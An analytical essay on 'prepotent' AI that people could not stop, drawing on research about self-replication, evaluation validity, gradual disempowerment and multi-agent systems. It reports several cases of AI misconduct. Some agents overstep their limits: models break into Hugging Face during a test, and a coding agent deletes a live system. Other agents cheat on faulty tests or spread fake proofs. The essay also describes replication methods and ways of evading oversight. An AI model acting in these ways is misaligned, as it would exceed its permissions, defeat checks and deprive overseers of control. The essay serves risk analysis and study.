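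The evidence is weak mainly because the experiments were artificial. Of the 25 assessments, seven were rated "reasonable" for construct validity, one for content validity and none for external validity. Many studies placed a model in an invented crisis or gave it strong hints about what to do, so it is hard to know whether the same behaviour would appear in ordinary use.

The verdict on autonomous replication matters a great deal because Critch and Krueger think fast copying is one of the abilities that might be enough by itself to make a system prepotent. The label "speculative" is slightly misleading, since the two studies of replication both passed the validity checks but have conflicting results. Pan and colleagues found evidence that AI systems could replicate, while Black and colleagues tested many of the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Neither study showed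 a system that could keep copying itself for long without human help while also obtaining money and computers and avoiding detection. A system would need to do much more than make one copy on a machine provided by researchers before the whole world would be unable to delete it.

No single verdict is reliable enough to lean on heavily. The three raters all agreed on only 45 of the 75 ratings, and nearly four-fifths of their individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so the method does not separate good studies from mediocre ones very well. When Uuk and colleagues checked how much the raters' strictness mattered, they found that strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible with a stricter rater, while both agency and strategic deception could become highly plausible with a more generous one. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which, if anything,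 should have made the evidence look stronger than it is, because striking positive results attract more attention than negative ones.

The evidence is also old for this field, since it covers systems available up to mid-2025. The verdict on situational awareness already looks doubtful. It rests largely on one well-designed study in which models failed the tests, and on the worry that models which seemed to recognise a test had memorised it. Since then, the International AI Safety Report has described leading models as starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, and this ability has undermined Apollo's results. Uuk and colleagues define situational awareness more broadly than noticing a test, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. But on whether models notice tests, which matters most to testers, the newer evidence seems much more persuasive.

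By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus had reported growing evidence for every ability it associates with undermining control, including evading oversight, persuasion, and obtaining money or computing power. It still judged these abilities insufficient for a loss of control, and described recent experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about components of such a loss. It cited AI agents that earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and referred to "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species on the internet.

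Even perfect results on all eight properties would not settle whether a system was prepotent, because the properties describe the AI system and prepotence also depends on how well people could respond. RAND's emergency exercises examine the human response, but a proper assessment would have to determine whether a system with these particular abilities could defeat that particular response.

### Why the most important test may be impossible

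Better experiments could fix some of these problems, for example by using several models or ruling out memorisation, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that they could fix all of them. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties.

Autonomous replication shows why. To find out whether a program could spread through the world's computers, researchers could release it inside a sealed network. But a sealed network has few machines, no real owners defending them, and no real money to steal. Each step towards realism removes some of the protection, and a fully realistic test would mean releasing the program on the internet. If it then spread, the researchers would have caused the event they were trying to predict. A lack of convincing evidence that a program can spread this way is therefore only weak evidence that it can't.

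Prepotence is the extreme case because, by definition, humanity could not recover from a positive result in a direct test. Such a test could not be run to failure and then repeated, the way an engineer can load a bridge until it breaks and then build another.

Researchers could instead watch systems after release. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control, and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. These include conversations that users have published and unexpected connections between computers. Bollinger and colleagues are most confident about traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, since an agent that relies on such a model must contact one of them each time it reasons. This method works much less well if the agent runs on its own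 local machines.

They also argue that testers pay too little attention to what happens once an organisation starts using a system. In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine request to fix a bug. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues class this as a system working as designed. Testing the agent alone might have missed the problem, because the damage depended on where people had deployed the agent and what they had allowed it to do.

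Monitoring suits the second form of unrecognised prepotence, in which a system becomes dangerous after its release. But it has to detect the danger while people can still stop the system, and Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control may be so gradual that nobody can identify when it happened. A useful alarm would therefore have to go off early, and many of the systems that triggered it would have turned out to be harmless. People who hear too many false alarms may stop believing that the danger is real.

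## Does a prepotent AI have to be generally intelligent?

Critch and Krueger think that AI could cause human extinction "without ever achieving human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning capabilities". They name three capabilities, each of which might be enough to make a system prepotent. Two of them, outperforming the world's scientists and persuading nations to give up their resources, seem to require broad ability. The third, fast replication, looks narrow, but a narrow replicator would probably need a very capable designer.

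### Three capabilities

The first capability is technological autonomy, the ability to do original research and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. A system with this ability might build another system that was prepotent, or become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific work in the physical world until people could not contend with it. Critch and Krueger compare the position people would then be in to that of wild animals today, which can do nothing about the growth of human industry.

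An AI system has replication speed if it can copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus killing a large animal. The virus takes cells apart for materials to make more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus has to get past the immune system to do this, but it doesn't need general intelligence.

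Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one person's influential use of language during political unrest.

### Why not start from superintelligence?

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable relies on instrumental convergence. Even a system whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to keep people from switching it off and to take their computers, and a superintelligence would probably succeed.

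This argument assumes that the system works out what would serve its goal and acts accordingly, which is roughly what philosophers mean by rational agency. If a system answered questions brilliantly but had no goals of its own, the argument would not show that it would resist anyone. Critch and Krueger prefer not to depend on the assumption that advanced AI will have goals, though they do not claim that it will lack them. The virus example shows that something can be very hard to stop without wanting anything.

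Prepotence through technological autonomy is harder to achieve without agency. Suppose a system could outdo every scientist on Earth but did only the research its operators requested. The unstoppability condition assumes that everyone, including the operators, agrees to stop the system, so the operators would stop requesting research. To be prepotent, the system would have to start projects without being asked, or have already built something that people couldn't stop.

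Social acumen probably wouldn't make an AI system prepotent by itself, but it could help the system acquire the physical means to become so. If a system persuaded governments to hand over their mines and power stations, people could take them back once they all agreed to, unless machines by then ran and guarded the sites without human help. Hitler depended on soldiers, police and officials who obeyed him, and the armies of other countries defeated Germany in 1945. His example shows that persuasion can do enormous harm, but not that it can cause a change nobody could stop.

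### How broad does each capability have to be?

Technological autonomy requires a broad range of abilities. To outperform the world's researchers combined, a system would need to understand physics, chemistry, biology and manufacturing, and to judge which experiments were worth doing. Most definitions of AGI compare a system with individual people, so technological autonomy requires much greater research ability than AGI does. It is a lower standard only in that it doesn't require abilities unrelated to research, such as comforting a child.

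Social acumen also covers a wide range of knowledge and skills. A system that persuaded many nations to give up their resources would have to understand their laws, economies and histories, and change its approach when a government fell. Few people would call such a system narrow, even if it knew nothing about chemistry.

Replication is the best candidate for how a narrow AI system could become prepotent, but its definition makes the claim look stronger than it is. Anything that can consume the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene is prepotent almost by definition. The claim still depends on showing that a system without broad abilities could do this.

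### Could a narrow replicator keep ahead of people?

Life on Earth provides some evidence that an AI could be prepotent without being generally intelligent. About 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria with no intelligence began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, which changed the planet at least as much as humanity has. But the change took many millions of years, and nobody was trying to prevent it.

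Humans have stopped some replicators but not others. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, but influenza survives because it keeps changing. Its copies vary by accident, and those that existing immunity doesn't block can spread. Evolution can therefore let a replicator get past some human defenses without intelligence.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 blog post, applies this idea to AI agents such as those built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks. A few text files, totalling about 50 kilobytes, give each agent its character and aims. An agent could copy those files to a rented server and start a second agent there. Agents can also edit their own files, so copies would vary, and the ones best at spreading would become more common. The post warns that people might be able to suppress such a population early on but not after it had evolved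 for a while. It does not present these agents as a likely threat to human existence, and compares them to computer viruses, which cost a lot of money without endangering civilisation.

Evolution is a weaker defence for a replicator than it may seem. People can rewrite software, disconnect networks or turn off the power, which gives them more ways to respond than an immune system has. Trial and error also uses up a lot of copies, so a replicator that relies on it needs a large population before people begin a serious effort to remove it. Emotet, a malicious program mentioned in the post, was spreading again within a year after police forces from eight countries seized its servers in 2021. But criminals ran Emotet and could rebuild it, so its return is better evidence of human persistence than of what a program can do alone.

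A replicator would not have to stay ahead of people for long if it could finish spreading before they worked out how to respond. A program can copy itself in seconds, but only to computers that people have built and supplied with electricity. To grow beyond those, it would have to mine metals, make chips and build power stations, which involve thousands of kinds of jobs. A system that could do all of them would be close to technological autonomy.

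A narrow system could be prepotent. One example would be a tiny machine that makes copies of itself from common materials, as a bacterium does. If the copying ran out of control, the result would be what writers call "grey goo". The machine itself could be extremely stupid, but its designer would need science far beyond today's, so something with much broader abilities would probably have to exist first.

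An AI could also become prepotent because people depend on it, which requires neither replication nor general intelligence. A food-delivery planner that people could not turn off without causing a famine might be good only at scheduling. It could be prepotent if its impact were large enough, though only on the feasible-effort reading. Dependence is perhaps the most convincing route to prepotence without general intelligence. Critch and Krueger don't list it, but they don't present their list as complete.

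### Does the system need to plan?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, agrees that AI could disempower humanity without being an AGI or a superintelligence. But the report, written for Open Philanthropy, concentrates on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
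- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a planner by this standard. It lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world contains only the board, so it could not represent what would happen if someone tried to turn it off.

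Carlsmith includes planning and awareness because a system that has them can work against the people trying to control it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem in time.

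The weak point in this argument is the phrase "already has". A replicator gains power with every copy, whether or not it has a plan. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer comparisons than nuclear waste, but says that they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. That is true, and it makes them easier to outwit, but it does not limit how far they can spread. Carlsmith still seems right about which systems are *most likely* to escape human control, because people have many ways to stop a system, and one that could anticipate them would be far more dangerous.

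Carlsmith also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger. He deliberately sets his low enough to include some systems that might not threaten anyone. By contrast, Critch and Krueger's three capabilities are so demanding that a system might become dangerous well before it had any of them.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a blog post from 2025, emphasises strategy even more. It recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. These agents would have the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting how people and organisations will behave, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years while adjusting to events. An agent with these skills would not have to be an AGI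 on most definitions. For example, it would not need to be able to physically turn a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay somebody to do that.

The milestone of strategically superhuman AI is closer to prepotence than AGI is, because it compares a system with organised groups of people and takes the system's resources into account. One reader objected that a small agent running on a laptop, with hardly any money, would not mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent would count as strategically superhuman only if it had the means to rival the most capable human groups.

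Another reader pointed out that the standard rises if people use AI to improve their own strategy. Agents would then have to be better still to outdo them, and might never manage it. The author agreed this was possible but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the methods that helped people. The unstoppability condition would also become harder to meet, since better tools would let people stop systems they can't stop today.

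The post claims that existential risks from AI will not come before agents that match humans at strategy. Critch and Krueger's virus directly challenges this, because a sufficiently fast replicator would need no strategy. But the post could still be right about the order of events if only a very capable designer could make such a replicator, and that designer was an AI system with strategic skills. A laboratory that watched only for strategic agents would still be taking a risk, since the designer could be a team of people using AI tools with no strategic ability.

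### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think talk of "intelligence" confuses capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better technology gives them vastly more power. Carlsmith makes the related point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

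Narayanan and Kapoor divide a loss of control into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems great power, and that power then escapes human control. They expect capability to keep growing, perhaps indefinitely, but think that people can block the first step by restricting what systems can access, monitoring them and building in fail-safes.

This objection partly supports Critch and Krueger, because prepotence is itself a kind of power. It also shows that their list includes abilities, such as technological autonomy and social acumen, but not the resources and access a system would need to use them. A system that could outdo every scientist alive would change very little if it had no laboratory, no money and no connection to the outside world.

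The argument is less reassuring about how systems get access. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them "as quickly as possible" would soon be shut down. But a system can also take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend hardening important infrastructure against attack, which should work against rogue AI systems as well as criminals if people do it early enough.

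They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception, which they attribute to the machine's speed, because a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, but removing a fast replicator might be one, because the defenders' judgement is of little use if copies appear faster than anyone can delete them.

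### What can the systems of late 2026 do?

AI systems are closer to replication than to the other two capabilities, though only in a slow form. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a 2026 Palisade Research report, which found that AI models could copy themselves to other machines without human help. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that such results mean immediate danger. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

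Small models are much easier to move. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculated in October that small models would match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

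The researchers simplified the tests by removing some of the security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the model in control ran on other machines. This is a fair criticism of the evidence so far, but a much weaker reason to expect that models will remain unable to replicate, since they are improving at the missing steps.

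Zhou and Freeman think such a replicator would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to turn off. It could also work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't do. That ability comes from a language model with fairly general skills, so the replicator that seems nearest would be more general than a virus but less general than an AGI. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

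A replicator that survived permanently would not necessarily be prepotent. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days without slowing, one infected device would become a billion in about three months. But a billion ovens and TV boxes running small models would have far less effect on the Earth than humanity does, unless the models found a much more powerful way to act. At present, more capable models are harder to copy unnoticed. OpenClaw-style agents avoid this trade-off by copying only their text files and using a large model that runs elsewhere. Whoever runs the large model can cut them off, though the agents might switch to another one.

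Progress towards technological autonomy is fastest in AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in the CORE-Bench test in 2024, and had reached the top of its scale fifteen months later. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks. It found that they could choose practical directions, build working solutions and improve them, but concluded in August that they were still more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers. Such conclusions can go out of date within months. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

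Even that would fall short of the technological autonomy Critch and Krueger describe, which covers all kinds of engineering, not just training models. A system that could improve itself might quickly acquire the other engineering skills, but it would still need to run physical experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that drug trials and tests of economic policy take time no matter how clever the researcher is.

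The evidence is thinnest for social acumen. Uuk and colleagues rated AI's ability to change people's minds as only weakly plausible, with evidence limited to few studies, narrow experiments, or both. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticise experiments in which subjects who agree give up nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that goes to charity. Such experiments are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a government to give up its power stations. But their prediction applies less well to the gradual route, in which a government might hand over its power stations a little at a time, for good reasons at each step, without being persuaded to act against its interests.

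## Can many AI systems be prepotent together with no one in charge?

A government might gradually hand control of its power stations to six AI systems sold by six competing companies. None of the six would have to be prepotent on its own. But if they and the systems running the mines, factories and ports together transformed the Earth, and people could not stop them, the whole collection would be prepotent, even though nobody had planned it or was in charge.

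Critch and Krueger allow for many AI systems to be prepotent together with no one in charge, because their definition of an AI system covers units that neither cooperate nor share an owner. This broad definition is useful because it includes cases that would be missed by examining each unit separately. Suppose people can shut down 50 automated companies a month, but the remaining companies can set up 60 replacements in that time. People could easily stop any one company but not the whole group, so a regulator who examined the companies one by one would find nothing prepotent.

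A drawback of the broad definition is that if one program is prepotent, so is the collection of that program and a thermostat. Looking for the smallest prepotent collection is more informative. If that collection were the automated mining, chip-making and electricity companies together, people could prevent prepotence by keeping control of any one of those industries, as long as nothing else could take its place.

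### Two groups and one prepotent system

In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A's system became prepotent by adopting an algorithm that Group B had published. Even if each group had accurately checked its own work beforehand, neither check would have covered the combination. Group A would have concluded that its system was not prepotent, because it lacked a key ability, and Group B would have concluded that an algorithm in a public archive does nothing by itself.

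Checking every combination of system and algorithm would be a huge job. If 200 powerful systems were in use and each could adopt any of 5,000 published algorithms, there would be a million pairs to check, not counting cases where a system adopts two new algorithms at once.

Critch and Krueger call this "uncoordinated" development, because no single team is responsible for the result. They add that some members of both groups might see the danger and carry on anyway, since each group still gains from its own product, much as countries keep emitting carbon. To avoid such cases, they want well-respected assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. Without such assessments, the world might accumulate "AI pollution" that eventually became lethal.

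The comparison with pollution is good but not perfect. A single country cannot prevent climate change by cutting its own emissions. Group A, however, could have prevented this disaster on its own by forbidding its system to adopt new methods without approval, even though nobody was responsible for the whole outcome.

### Why powerful systems are likely to multiply

Critch and Krueger expect that many people will normally use many powerful AI systems. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after one person or institution can effectively delegate work to one powerful AI system, others will probably have incentives to share control of the system or to copy its abilities. Outsiders will want a say in anything so influential. The system's makers may disagree about how to use it, especially if they didn't expect it to work so well. They can also earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories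 will try to build their own.

Incentives do not guarantee that systems will multiply. Many countries have had a motive to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. A bomb requires rare materials, though, while software is very easy to copy, so the thesis is probably right about AI.

Having more systems makes a serious mistake more likely. Suppose ten groups each run a nearly prepotent system, and each has a 5% chance of accidentally making it prepotent. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group does so is:

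1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Systems can also jointly cause effects that none of their owners intended. On 6 May 2010, interactions between trading programs from many competing firms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell use this "flash crash" as an example of harm for which nobody is responsible. People reversed the damage afterwards, so the crash did not come close to meeting either condition for prepotence. It is a precedent only for automated systems together causing trouble faster than people can respond.

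Critch and Krueger do not predict whether people will manage such interactions well. They give the internet's technical rules as an encouraging example, because a community with no formal hierarchy agreed on them. Their discouraging example is the First World War, in which generals used tactics not yet adapted to machine guns and mustard gas.

### An economy that no longer needs people

In Critch and Krueger's other case of uncoordinated development, the prepotent system is an economy. Idealistic people set up companies that run themselves, hoping to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. These companies outcompete human-run companies. Some move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to the rest. Eventually a combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without any human workers or customers. People then have nothing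 the companies need, so they lose the influence that comes from trade. Critch and Krueger think this "could constitute prepotence" for the machine economy as a whole.

The last step needs more support. People with nothing to sell would lose their influence through trade, but they could still try to stop the systems in other ways, such as cutting power cables.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a longer story about such an economy. ("Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one.) Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes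 it hard to argue in court that they are doing harm. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the original story, the companies had switched to digital currencies, but in another version banks automate to keep up with them. The ending is always the same, and Critch attributes it to competitive pressure. This pressure is a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to continue after a disturbance and does not depend on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and different people can take the lead along the way. It may be easier to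 persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one member away from the restaurant.

If Critch is right, making one company's AI safe or shutting it down would not be enough, because a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems. But the stories are weak evidence that the process is robust, because Critch chose to end them all the same way. Another author could have written one in which a government intervenes.

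A process can also be robust in Critch's sense without being prepotent. Competition between companies, for example, now works through managers, investors and customers, and the competitive pressure would disappear if they all agreed to stop. It would persist only if the machines could keep competing without people.

Some institutions may start to move in that direction fairly soon. Anthropic expects institutions to become "agent-only" where AI agents outcompete people on speed or cost. Such institutions would be much less than a whole economy, which would also need mines, factories and power stations that ran without human labour.

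Critch also tells a much faster version, in which automated organisations build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If no factory ran out, one would become about 60 million in ten days. No existing factory can do anything like this, and Critch takes no position on how quickly such an economy could grow.

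Critch and Russell retell the slower story under "diffusion of responsibility" in their classification of risks. They admit that it may seem strange for an industry to threaten the world, but point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate. They also describe ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to survive.

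### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that people could lose control without a sudden leap in AI abilities and without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments, economies and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI could fill all these roles more cheaply, the institutions would have less reason to serve people, who would also have fewer ways to make them do so.

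States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of how this works, because a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that repairing one institution can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

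The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain rich but have less and less say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could involve prepotent AI if the change were large enough and nobody could reverse it. Relative disempowerment would be much harder to notice, since measures such as economic growth would look excellent.

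Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but much of their argument is about why people would fail to cooperate. They argue that companies that kept human staff would go bankrupt, and countries that kept human officials would fall behind their rivals. These obstacles don't count towards unstoppability, because that condition assumes everyone agrees to stop. A world could therefore be well on the way to gradual disempowerment without containing a prepotent AI.

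In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that the process would disempower everyone. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and land and could have AI systems invest their money. Governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Davidson thinks a few people are more likely to end up with nearly all the power. He considers total disempowerment with well-aligned AI about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate.

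If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment would usually not produce prepotent AI, because a few people would control all the machines and could turn them off if they all agreed to.

His argument depends on legal ownership continuing to give people real control, and sometimes it doesn't. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide what it collects. But people who stand to lose power usually notice and often resist, as British kings did. Charles I fought a war with Parliament and was beheaded.

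Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to gradual scenarios in general. He thinks they include the feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political movements and conflict. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly into disempowerment, but a weaker reason to think that people would prevent it, because social conflict can also make cooperation harder.

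Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond. That is true, but people would also come to depend more on the machines during that time.

### If everyone agreed to stop

Critch and Russell's story seems to contradict itself. By the time people realise that the companies are dangerous, the facilities are so "pervasive, secure, and necessary for serving our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. Yet in the best ending people do shut them down, and then suffer decades of deprivation and possibly famine.

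Both statements could be true, each under a different reading of "unstoppable." On the strict reading, the economy in this ending was stoppable all along, because people did stop it. It may still have been unstoppable on the feasible-effort reading, under which only bearable sacrifices count.

A machine economy would be much easier to stop if everyone agreed to stop it. In the version of Critch's story where the banks automate, governments leave the companies alone because a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. If everyone agreed, those people would side with the governments, and an economy that still needed human technicians or guards would soon struggle to keep running.

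Whether the machines count as prepotent under the feasible-effort standard therefore depends mainly on how much people rely on them. Under the strict standard, the answer depends at first on how much the machines still rely on people. These two kinds of reliance can change at very different times, as the illustrative stages below show.

| Stage | Strict reading | Feasible-effort reading |
|---|---|---|
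| Companies automate, but people could still run them | Stoppable | Stoppable |
| People depend on automated companies for food and medicine, and the machines need human technicians | Stoppable, perhaps at the cost of famine | Unstoppable |
| The machines can supply and repair themselves, but people could still destroy them | Stoppable by force | Unstoppable |
| The machines can defend or rebuild their sites faster than all of humanity can destroy them | Unstoppable | Unstoppable |

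The verdicts agree at first, differ in the middle two stages, and agree again in the last, when the economy is both self-sufficient and able to withstand anything people could do to it. Self-sufficiency alone is not enough, because people could still blow up the power stations of an economy that needed nothing from them.

People's options would depend on who made and operated their weapons. If automated companies supplied the drones, fuel and spare parts, people would become less able to attack the economy as it grew. Automating armies and police forces might therefore make the verdicts agree sooner than automating offices would. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. If machines replaced them, getting every human to agree would no longer bring the security forces onto humanity's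 side.

The readings could also give the same verdict earlier, while the machines were still quite weak. Under the strict reading, the harm a shutdown would do matters only if it keeps people from finishing the shutdown. If dismantling the machine economy took two years and the world had three months of food, people might starve before they finished, even if no machine resisted.

They could also agree on what "stoppable" means. If people stored food and relearned how to run farms and hospitals themselves, an economy in the second stage would return to the first. This would be much harder once the machines could supply themselves and no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

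### Would governments and markets prevent it?

Critch thinks AI is far more likely to cause human extinction through interactions among many systems and institutions than through one system failing to do what its user wants. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from two or more societies gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a single system or group taking over the world.

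Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, found Critch's arguments for worrying about interactions reasonably convincing, but disagreed that interactions were the much greater danger. He estimated a 10% chance that systems that do not try to do what people want would cause an existential catastrophe, if people concerned about the long-term future made no special effort to prevent it. He gave the dangers of interaction roughly similar weight. His main reply to Critch was that governments, regulators and national security agencies already work to prevent such problems, especially any that could plausibly cause extinction.

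Shah's reply is strongest when a danger is sudden and obvious. Governments have so far avoided nuclear war, for example, but they have done much worse with climate change, which builds up slowly as a by-product of things people want. A machine economy that began by making nearly everyone richer would be more like climate change in this respect.

Critch and Krueger, who wrote the 2020 report together, disagree about whether companies can be relied on to get one AI system to do what one user wants. Critch expects companies to solve this problem because customers will not pay for a system that does something else. He therefore thinks researchers can do more good by working on interactions between systems, which are nobody's job to fix. Krueger does not think economic incentives will solve the single-system problem well enough or soon enough.

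The evidence so far favours Krueger's view. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its models from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the models broke in anyway. If companies build an automated economy out of systems like these, people will face both problems at once.

Some critics of Critch's essay go further and argue that his stories depend on individual systems failing. They say an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn them that the company was helping to destroy the world's farmland. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his account, the AI at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to stop checking, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would go back to checking, but none can safely do so first.

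This is a believable account of how boards might give up small amounts of control. It is harder to believe that they would all ignore clear warnings that they would die, or that no government would force them to slow down.

Critics also doubt that caring about people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose all income came from investments, and the economy as a whole reinvested 99% of it, while human owners reinvested 95% and lived on the rest. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the owners' wealth would have grown by:

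10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900 times

Their share of the total would have fallen by less than a third, and they would be enormously rich. If this is roughly right, ordinary competition would take a very long time to push people out. Theft or war could do it much faster, so much depends on whether governments can still protect people's property.

### Groups of agents that behave differently from their members

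*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) compares how often AI agents cheat alone and in teams. The agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. Honest agents either wrote correct code, which failed the faulty test, or reported that the test was broken. Cheating agents wrote code to pass it, against their instructions.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file listing the code their teammates had submitted in earlier rounds, and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated.

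The agents could not have learned this from their teammates, because the file was still empty in the first round. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence that told teams their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A company that tested an agent under one set of instructions could therefore badly misjudge how thousands of copies would behave under another.

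Cheating spread between agents in an experiment at Google DeepMind. According to the technology site tbreak, researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. But groups can also resist bad behaviour. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without any person telling them to.

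In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from real attacks that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. One hacking group, for example, got around an AI system's safeguards by dividing its campaign among several agents.

All of this falls far short of prepotence. Vaid's agents cheated on programming exercises, owned nothing, and ran on computers that people could switch off. One sentence in their instructions greatly changed their behaviour, so people still had a lot of influence over them. The DeepMind experiment and the real attacks support only the claim that testing systems separately is not enough. A test closer to the machine economy would remove the cheating agents one at a time and measure whether the others replaced them faster than the researchers could remove them.

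## When is a prepotent AI misaligned, and could one be safe?

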